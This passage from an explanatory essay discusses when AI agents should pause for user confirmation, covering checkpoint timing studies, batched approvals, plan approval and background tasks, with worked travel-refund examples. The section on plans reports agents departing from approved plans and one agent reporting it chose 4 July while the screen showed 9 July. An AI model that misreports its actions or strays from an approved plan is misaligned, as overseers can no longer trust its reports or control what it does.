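3. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a 12-step image-editing task, and each step takes 10 seconds to redo. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo three, which takes 30 seconds.

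Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 when people checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.5 percent. The checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Even so, 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks, and most didn't find them disruptive.

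The agent made a mistake in six of every seven tasks, so people would save less time with a more reliable agent. The larger limitation is that the model counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step. If step 7 sends an email, a check after step 8 comes too late to stop it. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

The two kinds of check are fairly easy to combine. The harness can require a check immediately before each irreversible step and let the model schedule any others around those. If the preview of an irreversible step also shows the work so far, the user can review both in one interruption.

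Occasional questions can also make the agent more successful. Mozannar and colleagues gave Magentic-UI a simulated user with extra knowledge about each of 162 research tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, so the questions explain only part of the gain.

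### Several actions in one preview

Two Magentic-UI users wanted the agent to combine several questions into one interruption. If each interruption breaks a user's concentration for five minutes, asking about ten deletions separately disrupts 50 minutes of work, while asking about all ten in one list disrupts five minutes plus the time to read it.

The user may approve the list because most of it looks fine. An agent might propose to delete 40 emails, of which 39 are newsletters and one is from a client. The user reads the first few lines, sees newsletters, and presses "Delete 40 emails". Each email gets less of the user's attention than it would in its own preview, so d is lower.

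Grouping therefore works best for actions of the same kind with similar consequences, and when the user can untick any item. The harness should list unusual items first, or leave them out of the group and ask about them separately. In this example, the client's email should get its own question.

A total can also hide what each cancellation costs. Suppose the traveller wants to cancel a whole trip: the 9 March flight, a hotel and a train. A preview that shows "You will lose €310" is accurate, but €280 of that is for the flight, €30 is for the train, and cancelling the hotel is free. A traveller who sees the three amounts separately might keep the flight and ask the airline about changing the date.

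Order matters when actions depend on each other. If the traveller is replacing one flight with another, the agent should book the new flight before it cancels the old one. If the booking fails, the agent shouldn't cancel the old flight, even if the traveller approved both actions. The harness can enforce this by recording that the approval to cancel depends on the booking succeeding.

### Approving a plan before the details are known

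Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan before they start. In Magentic-UI, the agent writes a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit them before pressing "Accept Plan". Seven of the 12 participants changed plans to add their own preferences. This is much easier to do before the agent starts than after it has done a lot of work without them.

A plan is useful for settling the method, but it is often too vague for a user's approval to count as consent to an irreversible step. A user who approves "Find the Lisbon booking and cancel it" doesn't know whether the search will find two bookings or how much will be refunded, because the agent hasn't looked yet.

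Agents also depart from their plans. Mozannar and colleagues report that Magentic-UI often did more within a step than the step described. In an earlier study of eight people using three agents, Zhou and colleagues found that the most common error was an agent taking a different action from the one it listed. One agent planning a trip reported choosing 4 July when the screen showed 9 July. Someone who had approved "4 July" in the plan would have had no reason to check the date again.

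Three Magentic-UI users found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. They have a point, since they had just told the agent what they wanted. The agent can skip that approval if it instead asks for confirmation just before the irreversible step, when it can show the exact booking and refund.

The user can also set limits in the plan, such as a minimum refund for a named flight, so the agent needn't ask again if the airline's terms meet them.

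### Jobs that run while the user is away

Several participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave tasks running in the background, and one said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose. For these users, the main drawback of a question may be the hours the agent spends waiting for an answer.

Suppose the traveller asks the agent at 10 pm to move the Lisbon trip to April, then goes to bed until 7 am. At 11 pm the agent is ready to cancel the March flight and has three hours of other work left, such as comparing hotels. As before, the airline cuts the refund from €120 to €60 at midnight.

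| What the agent does | When everything is finished | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 11 pm and waits | 10 am | €60 |
| Defers the cancellation and does the other work | Just after 7 am | €60 |
| Asks at 10 pm, before the traveller goes to bed | 2 am | €120 |

If the traveller would pay €6 to have everything finished three hours sooner, stopping to wait for an answer costs more than the €2.52 that asking saves on average. But if the agent defers only the cancellation and continues with the other tasks, the traveller loses almost no time, so asking is still worthwhile.

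An agent that keeps working while it waits for a confirmation may waste time if that work assumes the answer will be yes. It could spend three hours planning an April trip and then learn that the traveller wants to keep the March flight. If the chance of this is 2 percent, the expected waste is under four minutes of the agent's time, so it should normally carry on, as long as it only searches and drafts. It shouldn't buy the April ticket, because the traveller would have two flights if they said no in the morning.

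Asking at the start gives the best result here, but the agent has to know what to ask. It can spend the first minute or two on steps that change nothing, such as searching the bookings and looking up the refund terms, and then ask the traveller all its questions at once. If it asks before searching, the traveller approves a plan without knowing the details. Some questions will still come up only at 3 am, and the agent should defer those.

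An agent should stop when something seems to have gone wrong. If it finds thousands of files missing, for example, it shouldn't keep working in the same folder, because new files can overwrite data that someone might still be able to recover.

A deferred question also has to make sense to someone who has just woken up. Two Magentic-UI users found it hard to return to a running task, and one of them struggled to work out what the agent had done in the meantime. Two participants suggested showing a summary of each task's current state. The agent could put this summary beside the morning preview.
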